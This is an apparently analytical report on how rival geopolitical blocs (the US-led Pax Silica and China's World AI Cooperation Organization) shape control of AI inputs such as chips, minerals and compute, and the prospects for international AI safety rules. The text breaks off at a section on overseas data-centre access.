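# Rival blocs and the governance of advanced AI: how a divided world could agree on safety rules, or fail to

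## Blocs, the inputs of AI, and what there is to agree on

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules, agreements and institutions through which states try to contain AI's dangers. It has grown since the early 2020s, as states have also begun to form coalitions around the inputs to advanced AI, chiefly chips, critical minerals and energy. The United States leads one such coalition, Pax Silica, while China has promoted its own governance body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few firms in a few countries can train. A safety rule is a binding or political commitment that limits how firms and governments develop, test or use such systems. Safety rules achieve little if one of the few countries with such firms stays out.

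A bloc is a group of states that coordinate policy in a field and restrict outsiders in that field. Twenty governments that publish a common method for testing AI systems and let anyone use it are a forum. They would become a bloc if they agreed to withhold chips from everybody else. The term is often used more loosely. *Bloc Diplomacy* (2023), written for Diplomatic Courier by James Goodby, a former US arms control negotiator, and the historian Ken Weisbrode, defines a bloc by a common goal, a self-image that sets its members apart from some other state or group, and the members' choices about whether to oppose outsiders or work with them. Goodby and Weisbrode concede that scholars have no agreed typology of blocs. They also stress that today's blocs overlap and trade with one another, unlike the closed camps of the Cold War, so a country may belong to one bloc for defence and another for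 trade.

A super-bloc is a continent-sized bloc whose members aim to secure most of their own resources, industry and defence. The term is a descriptive label, not an established theory, and there is no agreed threshold for how self-sufficient a group of states must be to qualify.

A boundary state is a country that depends on more than one bloc for trade, technology or security and could move towards any of them. Malaysia is a fair example. Western governments want more rare earth refining outside China, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) credits Malaysia with part of its recent growth. But *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports trade data consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips through Malaysia to China, which the US government is trying to prevent.

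### From pan-regions to scenarios

The idea of dividing the world into continent-sized units is about a century old. Between the world wars, unstable currencies, war debts and dependence on imported raw materials pushed governments towards self-sufficiency, and German geographers developed a theory that fit this aim. Karl Haushofer, a general turned professor, adopted the Swedish political scientist Rudolf Kjellén's idea that the state is an organism that must grow. According to Mamadouh and Müller's *Political Geography and Geopolitics*, he then proposed four "pan-regions". Germany would control one of them, Eurafrica, which consisted of Western Europe, Central Europe and all of Africa.

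The number of regions varied. The world map in Haushofer's *Geopolitik der Pan-Ideen* (1931), which the University of Nottingham reproduces, shows five "pan-ideas", while other German writers of the 1930s preferred three regions under American, European and Japanese dominance. Mamadouh and Müller's explanation, which also applies to super-blocs, is that a geographer who is free to choose the criteria can justify almost any border. After 1945 German geographers dropped the subject because their discipline had served a war of expansion.

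The idea did poorly when later writers checked it against events. O'Loughlin and van der Wusten (1990), in *Political Geography of Panregions*, compared the three-region model with six indicators, including diplomatic ties, air traffic, trade and investment, and arms sales. They concluded that Eurafrica described the world less well than it had before the Second World War, because colonial ties had weakened and non-European states had become active in Africa. They focused on Africa, so their result doesn't settle how well the model fits the other regions. The American writer James Burnham had expected three super-states to form around the United States, Germany and Japan, a forecast that influenced the three warring powers in George Orwell's *1984*. The National Interest's *Blocpolitik* calls him a poor prophet because the war left two superpowers, with Japan on the American side and Germany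 split between them.

The word is nonetheless in use again. In *Panregions Reborn* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), Lorenzo Beriozza argues that supply-chain insecurity and strategic rivalry are again producing continental blocs, and that the states between them become pressure points. His opinion piece relies on examples, such as China's Belt and Road investments, rather than measurement. Even he thinks a Euro-African space is less likely than it once seemed.

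Two scenario exercises treat the same possibility more carefully. *Global Trends 2040*, a study by the US National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), contains five scenarios. One of them, *Separate Silos*, imagines a 2040 in which the world has divided into economic and security blocs around the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and India. The council does not forecast this outcome. In this scenario, states raise trade barriers to conserve resources, and smaller powers join a bloc for protection and to pool supplies. AI, new energy sources and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) help make the blocs economically viable, but consumer prices rise sharply and innovation withers because talent no longer moves between blocs. The large militaries avoid fighting each other directly, but small conflicts break out at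 the edges of the blocs over scarce resources or opportunities in the Arctic and space, and nuclear weapons spread.

*Scenarios of Evolving Global Order* (Samson, Kalash and colleagues, 2024) is a similar exercise, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Its bloc-based world has an economic and a military version. In the economic version, regional trade agreements harden into something like a "Fortress North America", and countries rich in a single resource may form their own bloc. The paper's example is lithium, since six countries hold most of the world's reserves. In the military version, alliances pool capabilities, and AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, might widen its scope to AI and quantum technologies for defence. In this version, such alliances make regions safer in some respects while risking arms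 races between them. The paper states that its scenarios are not predictions and that none is ranked as more probable than the others.

Samson and colleagues cover AI more fully in a separate CIGI scenario about technological breakthroughs, which they say could unfold alongside the others. In it, three AI ecosystems diverge: one led by American firms, one under Chinese state control, and a European one built on regulation. Poorer economies have to align with one of them. Samson and colleagues think convergence is unlikely without global norms. But their bloc scenario assumes only that the United States, China and India operate in largely independent spheres, and it explicitly leaves room for agreements on some issues.

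Frontier AI is among the hardest things for any bloc to build alone, which casts some doubt on the intelligence council's assumption that AI would help blocs live apart.

### What goes into advanced AI, and where it comes from

The inputs of AI are chips, the minerals and machines needed to make them, energy, data centres, data, skilled people and capital. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The most advanced chip factories rely on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Both are choke points, meaning stages of a supply chain that one state or firm can close and others cannot quickly replace. The wider trade in AI-related goods includes ordinary semiconductors and computing equipment. Asia supplied 65% of these exports in 2025, with China at 18% and Taiwan at 12%, according to findings from the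 insurer Allianz Trade reported by Insurance Business.

Minerals give China its strongest position. The IEA calculates that in 2025 the largest refining country for a given mineral held 72% of the market on average, up from 70% in 2023, excluding rare earths. That country is Indonesia for nickel and China for the other main energy minerals. China led in refining 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracked in its 2025 outlook, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, are on the IEA's list of the materials most exposed to disruption, and gallium recently cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Rare earths are a partial exception because refining has begun to move elsewhere, though BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from a research institute of the Bank of Finland, describes the new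 capacity as relatively small.

China has also tripled the number of mineral tariff codes under its export controls since 2023, the year Goodby and Weisbrode described blocs as circuits in one open network. That network still exists, but governments have added many more controls on what passes through it.

Compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, lies mostly in the United States. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Other ways of counting give other answers:

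| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 (October 2026 estimate) | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known AI chip clusters, May 2025 | about three-quarters | 15% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% held by five American firms | just over 5% |

The cluster figures come from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, and the ownership figures come from its *Hyperscalers control most compute* and *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The Chinese ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound because they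 include only systems that could be verified. China's own chips do not yet close the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Data centres and their energy use follow the same pattern. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times the number in any other country, and they use more energy than those in any other region. The fuel and money behind local power stations often come from elsewhere. When the conflict in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis probably would not derail the growth of compute, though it could slow new data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

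Capital is split even more unevenly. The anonymous website *US vs China*, which draws on Stanford's index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures exclude state money, so they probably overstate the American lead. Data and skilled people are harder to assign to a country, because customs records don't cover them. Developers anywhere can copy text from the open web, while firms and governments hold private data where they collected it. Skilled people tend to gather around the leading developers, who are mainly in the United States and China.

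Neither of the two strongest powers has all the inputs of AI. The United States has most of the compute and capital but relies on Taiwanese factories and mostly Chinese refineries. China has the refineries but lacks the best chips.

### Why rivals have anything to discuss

A country that leads in AI keeps much of the gain, including profits, tax revenue, military advantage, and a say in how others use the technology. Other countries share some of the benefits through exported services or medical discoveries, but a government deciding how fast to let its firms move will mostly consider what its own country receives.

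The harms of AI, however, can cross borders. Malicious code that a criminal writes with AI in one country runs just as well on computers in another. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, people anywhere can copy them and may misuse them outside the authority of the developer's own regulator. An accident with a system connected to the internet can also spread to other countries. Samson and colleagues list mass disinformation, new security vulnerabilities and a possible loss of control among the dangers of a breakthrough, and none of these is confined to the country where the breakthrough occurs.

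Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state gains 12 by letting a firm release a system without full testing, and that the release carries expected damage of 30, of which 10 falls at home and 20 abroad. A government that counts only its own citizens will allow the release, since 12 is more than 10, but the world as a whole loses 18. An agreement is a way to make each government take into account the damage it causes abroad.

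Rival blocs need each other's consent only for dangers that cross borders, or for rules that would put either side at a disadvantage if it adopted them alone. A biased hiring tool or a badly designed benefits system does its damage mainly where someone uses it, so one country can deal with it through its own laws.

### Four steps of agreement

Four steps cover most proposals for what rivals could agree on. They range from the easiest, which requires almost no sacrifice, to the hardest, which requires a great deal.

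1. Shared vocabulary and test methods. Governments or their standards bodies agree on what counts as a serious incident or a dangerous capability, and how to measure it. The usual product is a technical standard, an agreed specification or test method that stays voluntary until a law or contract requires it. No one gives up a system or a plan, and two states can run the same test yet set different limits. Firms may still fight over the details, because a test can favour one country's products.

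2. Warning of incidents. Governments set up an incident channel, an agreed line for telling each other about serious AI accidents or attacks, such as the one Washington announced with Beijing in September 2026. The price is candour. A warning may reveal what a system can do or how badly its owner lost control of it, and outsiders will struggle to spot the warning that never came.

3. Limits on particular uses. States might promise to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, say, or not to turn it on hospitals and power grids. They keep their systems and forgo one application. Verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, becomes a serious problem at this point, since the same system can serve permitted and forbidden purposes and a breach may only come to light after the damage.

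4. Limits on development. These include a cap on the compute for a single training run, safety conditions that a developer must meet before starting a larger one, or a pause. They bear directly on who leads. They probably also require some form of inspection at data centres whose contents firms and armies regard as secret.

The order is a rough guide based on what each side gives up and how much it has to check. A cap so high that nobody plans to reach it could be easier to sign than a ban on something armies already do. Agreeing on an easy step also doesn't commit anyone to a harder one.

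The steps depend on one another, though. A warning helps only if sender and receiver agree on what counts as an incident. A limit on development would most likely rely on counting chips, because they are physical objects made in very few factories, and ideas and skilled people can't be counted in the same way. The parties would first have to agree on how to count, since China's share of the world's AI compute is 5, 10 or 15%, depending on whether the count is based on owners, shipments or known clusters.

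## How blocs form around chips, minerals and energy

Neither the United States nor China has every input AI requires, so each depends on some that foreign firms or governments control. In *Digital Disintegration*, an essay in *International Organization*, Weymouth (2025) bases a theory of bloc formation on this dependence. Its central term is the techno-bloc, a coalition of states and firms that controls key AI inputs and excludes others.

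### From a firm's grip on inputs to a coalition

Weymouth starts with the companies that control access to AI technology. Nvidia supplies 92% of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC makes 65% of the chips produced under contract for other firms. Nvidia's control rests partly on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, its own programming interface, so a developer who wants to leave Nvidia has to replace code as well as chips. OpenAI decides through its licence terms who may use its best systems. Weymouth calls such companies "digital warlords" and their ability to decide who gets access "infrastructural power". Armies and public services come to depend on technology that their governments do not direct.

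Trade law does little to restrain digital firms, because the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) bind only states. The agreements also sort trade into goods and services, but a humanoid robot that runs a language model is both. In Weymouth's view, the rules that cover digital trade mostly strengthen the firms, for example by protecting their intellectual property. Tax law has a similar gap, since it follows physical production while digital firms earn much of their income from assets they can move on paper to a low-tax country. Trade law does little to restrain governments either. Export controls and bans on foreign platforms mostly fall outside WTO rules or under their national security exceptions.

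Governments act alone where they can, through controls, bans and taxes on digital services. But these measures cannot supply a chip factory or power station that a country lacks, so even a powerful state needs partners. It offers the inputs it has and drops some barriers in exchange for access to technology or markets. In Weymouth's account, a techno-bloc differs from an ordinary alliance because firms are also parties to the bargain.

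In a 2025 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates sought Nvidia's best chips and offered cheap energy and money for infrastructure in return. It also agreed to adopt American security standards for the technology. American cloud companies and the Emirati firm G42 are to run a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. In Saudi Arabia, a group of American firms and the Saudi-backed company DataVolt announced $80 billion of joint projects, including $20 billion for data centres in the United States, so Gulf capital is also funding American infrastructure.

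Weymouth thinks firms and politicians usually both gain. Firms get resources, customers and predictable regulation, and politicians can show voters that they have secured a scarce technology. He also argues that a state could belong to more than one techno-bloc, such as one that shares compute and another that shares energy or harmonises regulation. The United States has recently tested how far blocs can overlap in this way.

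### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The first seven signatories were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, by the Washington think tank ITIF.

They signed a short, non-binding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*. It covers nearly everything that goes into AI: mineral refining, energy, chips, factories, transport, data networks and the most capable models. Its language is loose. Signatories "recognize", "believe" and "encourage", and their firmest promise is that they "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also agree that it is important to cooperate when they enforce their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technology. The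 declaration contains no budget, deadline or penalty, and it does not forbid signatories to trade with China. It does not name China, but its passages on overcapacity, dumping and "non-market practices" repeat familiar American complaints about Chinese industry.

Pax Silica's membership grew quickly. ITIF counts 25 signatories by August 2026, though not quite 25 countries, because the European Union signed as a body and several of its member states signed separately. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* puts the total at 24 at the coalition's June summit, including Kazakhstan, India, the Philippines, Argentina, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

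The Polish press agency PAP reported that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece all signed the Pax Silica declaration on Tuesday 23 June (*UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, published by XYZ.pl). The European Commission announced the EU's signature on 25 June, the day the summit opened. The two accounts are compatible if the Commission held its announcement until the summit.

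The European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it signed to make chip supplies more resilient, coordinate better with allies and create new business for European firms. It presented membership as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, weeks after adopting its own package to strengthen the continent's chip industry. Yurieva writes in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, a commentary for the European Consortium for Political Research, that France had needed persuading. Yurieva expects the EU to stay in the coalition while continuing with its own regulation, and leaves open how the other partners will respond.

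At the June summit, thirty-five governments, including some that had not signed the declaration, signed a separate text called the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, Japan's Foreign Ministry says the statement covers cooperation on AI innovation, research, computing infrastructure, energy and critical minerals. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should not look at AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". According to XYZ.pl, he had also told the *Financial Times* that the G7 and G20 are poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation. He offered Pax Silica as an alternative to projects such as the United Nations' Global Digital Compact.

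The coalition has begun to offer practical benefits. Members can join shared investment projects, and Helberg announced a "Pax Pass" to speed trusted partners' shipments of AI goods through Panama by checking and approving cargo in advance. A country outside the coalition loses nothing it had before, but its exporters might wait longer than their competitors.

On 15 November 2026 ten members of the coalition signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They agreed on a description of the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" they want to protect, and resolved to set up working groups. Five are proposed, on subjects including supply chains, security and AI adoption.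 The text refers to "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign, but the signing took place at a retreat for the coalition's "founders", so their absence may indicate little about their views.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's body has a firmer legal basis but a vaguer task. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it has its seat. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial,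 safe and fair direction".

Twenty-nine countries signed on the first day, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Kenya and Serbia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, also lists Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, bringing the total to 37 members.

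The count had reached 38 by November, when a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman referred to 38 "founding members", according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a personal blog post that does not name the extra state. Mchunu also reports that the standing committee of China's legislature had ratified the agreement. The spokesman described China as taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that most of the other signatories had yet to do so.

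SESEC describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up working groups. The organisation has three priorities:

- training and joint research, so that developing countries can use AI
- matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it
- supporting the UN's work on AI governance.

Any state may join WAICO. SESEC does not describe it as having any power to inspect members' laboratories, penalise members or set conditions for training models. Because WAICO is a treaty body, it could acquire such powers later more easily than a coalition based on a declaration could, but its members would have to agree.

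China's government presents WAICO as an answer to the demands of developing countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and made a similar argument, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", as KBC reported in *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. An Asian diplomat quoted by Reuters, in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, was more detached, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" and has been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build AI skills. A government with few chips and few engineers may care more about getting training than about who provides it.

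Pax Silica only partly meets the strict definition of a bloc. Its members coordinate policy, and several restrict exports to outsiders, though under their own laws rather than the declaration. WAICO is closer to a forum because it admits anyone and withholds nothing.

Neither coalition has a safety rule. The members of Pax Silica call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity but do not define them or require anything of developers. The San Francisco Declaration is about securing technology against thieves and hostile governments, and a dangerous model in a well-guarded data centre would meet its signatories' aims. WAICO's founders name safety as an aim but do not make it an obligation. Neither group has taken the first of the four steps towards agreement, a common definition of a serious incident or a dangerous capability. The vocabulary that the San Francisco signatories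 now share describes what to guard and doesn't cover what a model might do.

### The reported warning against joining both

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* quotes the letter: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The drafters argued that membership of Pax Silica could not coexist with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China. A US official told Reuters that the letter was meant to make clear that countries could not have it both ways.

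Reuters could not establish when the department would send the undated draft, and the department declined to comment. A commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, states as fact that Singapore had received a letter by August. It adds that the Trump administration had assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica meant no such choice. Reuters' account is more cautious and safer to rely on.

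Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both coalitions at the time, having signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June and the WAICO agreement in July. The United States argues that a government can hardly be a trusted partner in one technology system while it promotes a competing vision with a rival. China's embassy in Washington replied that politicising technology would only hold back AI worldwide. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) reported similar objections from Chinese analysts in the state-run *Global Times*.

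The draft is hard to reconcile with the documents it refers to. Signatories of the declaration did not promise exclusivity, and some recipients of the letter had signed only the looser statement. If Washington enforced the policy, Pax Silica would become a full bloc, and Weymouth's point about overlapping membership would hold only for arrangements that neither great power sees as a rival to its own.

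### Firm power or rivalry between states?

Weymouth argues that states build techno-blocs to deal with the power of private firms. A simpler explanation is that the United States and China compete, and each gathers partners against the other. One would expect agreements to place duties on firms if governments mainly fear firms, and to target foreign states if they mainly fear each other.

On this test, Pax Silica looks much more like a product of rivalry. Its members promise to mobilise the "immense creative and financial power of private industry" and to protect private investment. The dangers they list are dependence on suppliers, unfair trade practices and, in the San Francisco text, "hostile actors". Neither declaration limits Nvidia, TSMC or OpenAI. The draft letter is also about governments and their loyalties.

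The order in which countries joined is more mixed evidence. ASML and TSMC control the narrowest choke points in chipmaking, yet neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was among the first seven signatories. The Netherlands joined half a year later, and Taiwan's disputed status complicates any signature. Most founders had long-standing security ties to Washington. Weymouth concedes in a footnote that many techno-blocs form among states that were already aligned, but argues that firms such as ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron still shape those alignments. This seems right for the Netherlands, whose views on chip policy would matter far less to Washington without ASML.

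Weymouth's picture of firms beyond the reach of the state has held up less well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, a leading American developer, to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as The National reported. A government that can do this at short notice is hardly at the developer's mercy. Weymouth himself describes how Beijing makes private technology companies follow national priorities. The problem he identifies is more severe for countries that host none of these firms, since a ministry in Nairobi or Athens has no way to order Nvidia to do anything.

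The theory is also hard to refute. Weymouth counts both restraining a firm and recruiting it as ways for a state to manage the firm's power, so a treaty would support the theory whether it burdened Nvidia or enriched it. The more defensible reading is that control of inputs, by firms or states, determines who has something to trade, while rivalry between the great powers largely determines whom they shut out.

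### How far the split goes, layer by layer

Membership lists give little idea of how divided the technology is. The commentary in Caixin Global argues for an "asymmetric fracture", in which hardware can split into two systems but models cannot. It compares AI with the internet, where China's filters and various national data laws have divided what users see. The underlying network stayed whole because every network gains value from reaching more people. AI has no single base of that kind, and whether one of its layers can split depends on whether one actor can control it.

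Chips and minerals are the layer where commentators expect a real break between the blocs. Most suppliers of advanced chips, lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory are in countries that belong to Pax Silica or work closely with it, and governments can count physical goods and stop them at a border. But the break is far from complete, because smugglers have brought many chips into China.

WAICO's members have the advantage in minerals because they include the leading refining countries, China and Indonesia, although the organisation has no programme for using that advantage. Pax Silica's members include Australia and Kazakhstan, which have ores, but new refineries take years to build. The commentary also warns that the American side's position depends on lithography. If China mastered it, the choke point would disappear and the two hardware systems would diverge further.

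The Chinese and American systems overlap in cloud services. Weymouth cites a study by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins that found 97 Chinese cloud zones, or clusters of data centres, in 37 partner countries. They are most common in countries that trade heavily with China or belong to a regional grouping with it. Some of these projects come bundled with surveillance tools or identity systems, which makes it expensive to change supplier later. But a country can host Chinese and American data centres at once, and some governments mix suppliers on purpose. Germany, for instance, is developing an AI system for its public services using OpenAI's models in a cloud run by the German firm SAP.

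**Models.** Developers and companies around the world already run Chinese models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, whose makers have published the weights. No government can recall those copies. Distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, is also hard to stop and leaves few traces. Caixin Global concludes in a commentary that no export regime can contain what models can do, and that the likely outcome is the worst of both arrangements, in which the world pays for duplicated hardware and neither side gets the security it wanted.

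The argument is strong for weights that are already public and weaker for the newest systems. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic showed that a government can cut off foreigners' access to a closed model, and China has been considering limits on overseas access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business. Running published weights also requires chips, and a large model requires many, so a country that cannot buy enough hardware may have an excellent model and still be unable to serve it to its population. Models will therefore keep crossing borders as long as leading developers choose to publish them and their governments allow it.

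The best measurements concern scientific papers. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, it maps two networks of countries, one based on joint papers and the other on citations.

Raw counts would mislead, because large producers work with everybody. In 2021 France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia. Yet those 52 were almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, against about 5% for Italy. Gallo and colleagues therefore asked how much two countries would work together if only their size mattered. They generated 500 random networks for each year. On average these networks kept every country's number of partners and its total number of joint papers, but shuffled who worked with whom. The score for a pair of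 countries is

z = (observed links − average links in the random networks) ÷ standard deviation in the random networks

A score above 2 means that a pair of countries works together clearly more often than chance would predict. From 2017 to 2021, the United States had such ties with 46 countries and China had them with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan. Their own tie with each other did not reach the threshold.

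From 2000 to 2021, the score for the United States and China fell steadily for both joint papers and citations. The two countries have still published more papers together than any other pair since 2008. The number kept rising, but more slowly than the growth of research in both countries would predict.

Third countries followed several paths. Gallo and colleagues grouped the trends by shape and looked at the 30 most productive countries. Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan moved towards China and away from the United States. Set against the first signatories of Pax Silica, these results are striking:

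| First signatory of Pax Silica | Research ties with the United States, 2000–2021 | Research ties with China, 2000–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | closer | more distant |
| Japan | closer | closer |
| Israel | closer | closer |
| Australia | unclear (closer under one alternative method) | closer |
| South Korea | more distant | closer |
| Singapore | more distant | closer |

Of the six countries, only Britain had shifted its research ties in the direction its later membership in Pax Silica would suggest. The other five joined the American-led coalition after two decades of growing scientific ties with China. Research partnerships evidently did not determine which countries joined, and several members would suffer if Washington ever extended its demand to choose sides to scientific research.

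These data end in 2021, before the American chip controls of October 2022 and well before either coalition existed, so the trends may have changed since. The scores measure the direction of change rather than how closely countries work together. South Korea, for example, could move towards China for twenty years and still work more closely with the United States. Leading AI companies also keep much of their work unpublished, so the study describes academic science better than the most advanced work in industry.

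**Standards.** Caixin Global forecasts that the hardware split will produce two sets of technical standards. Nvidia owns CUDA, the closest thing to a common standard for AI software. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO, and setting standards is not one of them, but SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. They could do so without a formal decision. A ministry whose staff trained in Shanghai and whose systems run on a Chinese cloud would find it easiest to use the test methods that came with the training and the cloud.

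## How control over supplies changes bargaining about safety

A state that controls a choke point can refuse to supply a rival, or offer to keep supplying it in return for concessions. Governments could use this power to support a safety rule. So far they have used it in disputes over trade and military advantage, and those disputes are the best available evidence of how well it would work for safety.

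### Weaponized interdependence

The standard account is *Weaponized Interdependence*, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in *International Security* in 2019. It argues that a state with legal authority over a hub in a global network gains power over everyone who depends on that hub. Newcomers connect to whatever most others already use, so traffic collects in a few hubs. Farrell and Newman therefore argue that dependence in global networks is rarely as even as an older view assumed. That view held that trade restrains governments because two countries that need each other both lose from a quarrel.

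They describe two ways to use this power. In the "chokepoint effect", a state cuts an adversary off from the hub. In the "panopticon effect", it watches what passes through the hub to learn what others are doing. One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist finance after the September 2001 attacks, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. To do either, a government also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms that run the hub.

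The United States has such laws for chips, even though ASML is Dutch and TSMC Taiwanese. It claims authority over certain foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security widened that claim in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). China later made a similar claim. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), the controls Beijing announced in October 2025 were its first to cover products made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

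Cutting off physical goods takes longer to do harm than cutting off payments, which matters for bargaining. A bank that loses access to SWIFT is in trouble the same day, while a chip keeps running for years after a ban and a magnet factory can draw on its stocks.

### Chips, rare earths and the truce

Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its stated fear, in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that powerful AI in the wrong hands would support offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. When the Biden administration tightened the controls in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation.

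In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earth elements. They include dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift puts China's share of rare-earth refining above 90%, but Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) gives about 70%.

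Both sides tightened their trade restrictions that autumn. The Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) reported that some in the industry thought the change too severe to comply with. In October China added five more rare earths to its export control list, along with some processing technology and battery materials.

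Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States cut its overall tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, and China promised to buy soybeans and keep supplying rare earths, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026). China also suspended its October controls for a year, and Washington suspended the ownership rule for the same period. The rare-earth threat had thus helped China win a concession on a measure that American officials had presented as national security policy.

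The truce has held, with interruptions. In June 2026 China put export controls on ten American defence, aerospace and rare-earth companies after Washington expanded a blacklist. The two governments extended the truce in September. On 9 November China confirmed that its October 2025 controls would stay suspended until 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January. The licence requirements of April 2025 and a ban on sales to American military users have stayed in force throughout.

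These short extensions look deliberate. Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*, an AI-assisted digest of news reports, quotes Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, who expects Beijing to keep its promises "step by step". A suspended control keeps most of its value as a threat because the ministry that suspended it can restore it by issuing a short notice.

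### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

American chip controls long applied to shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in a data centre in Southeast Asia. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

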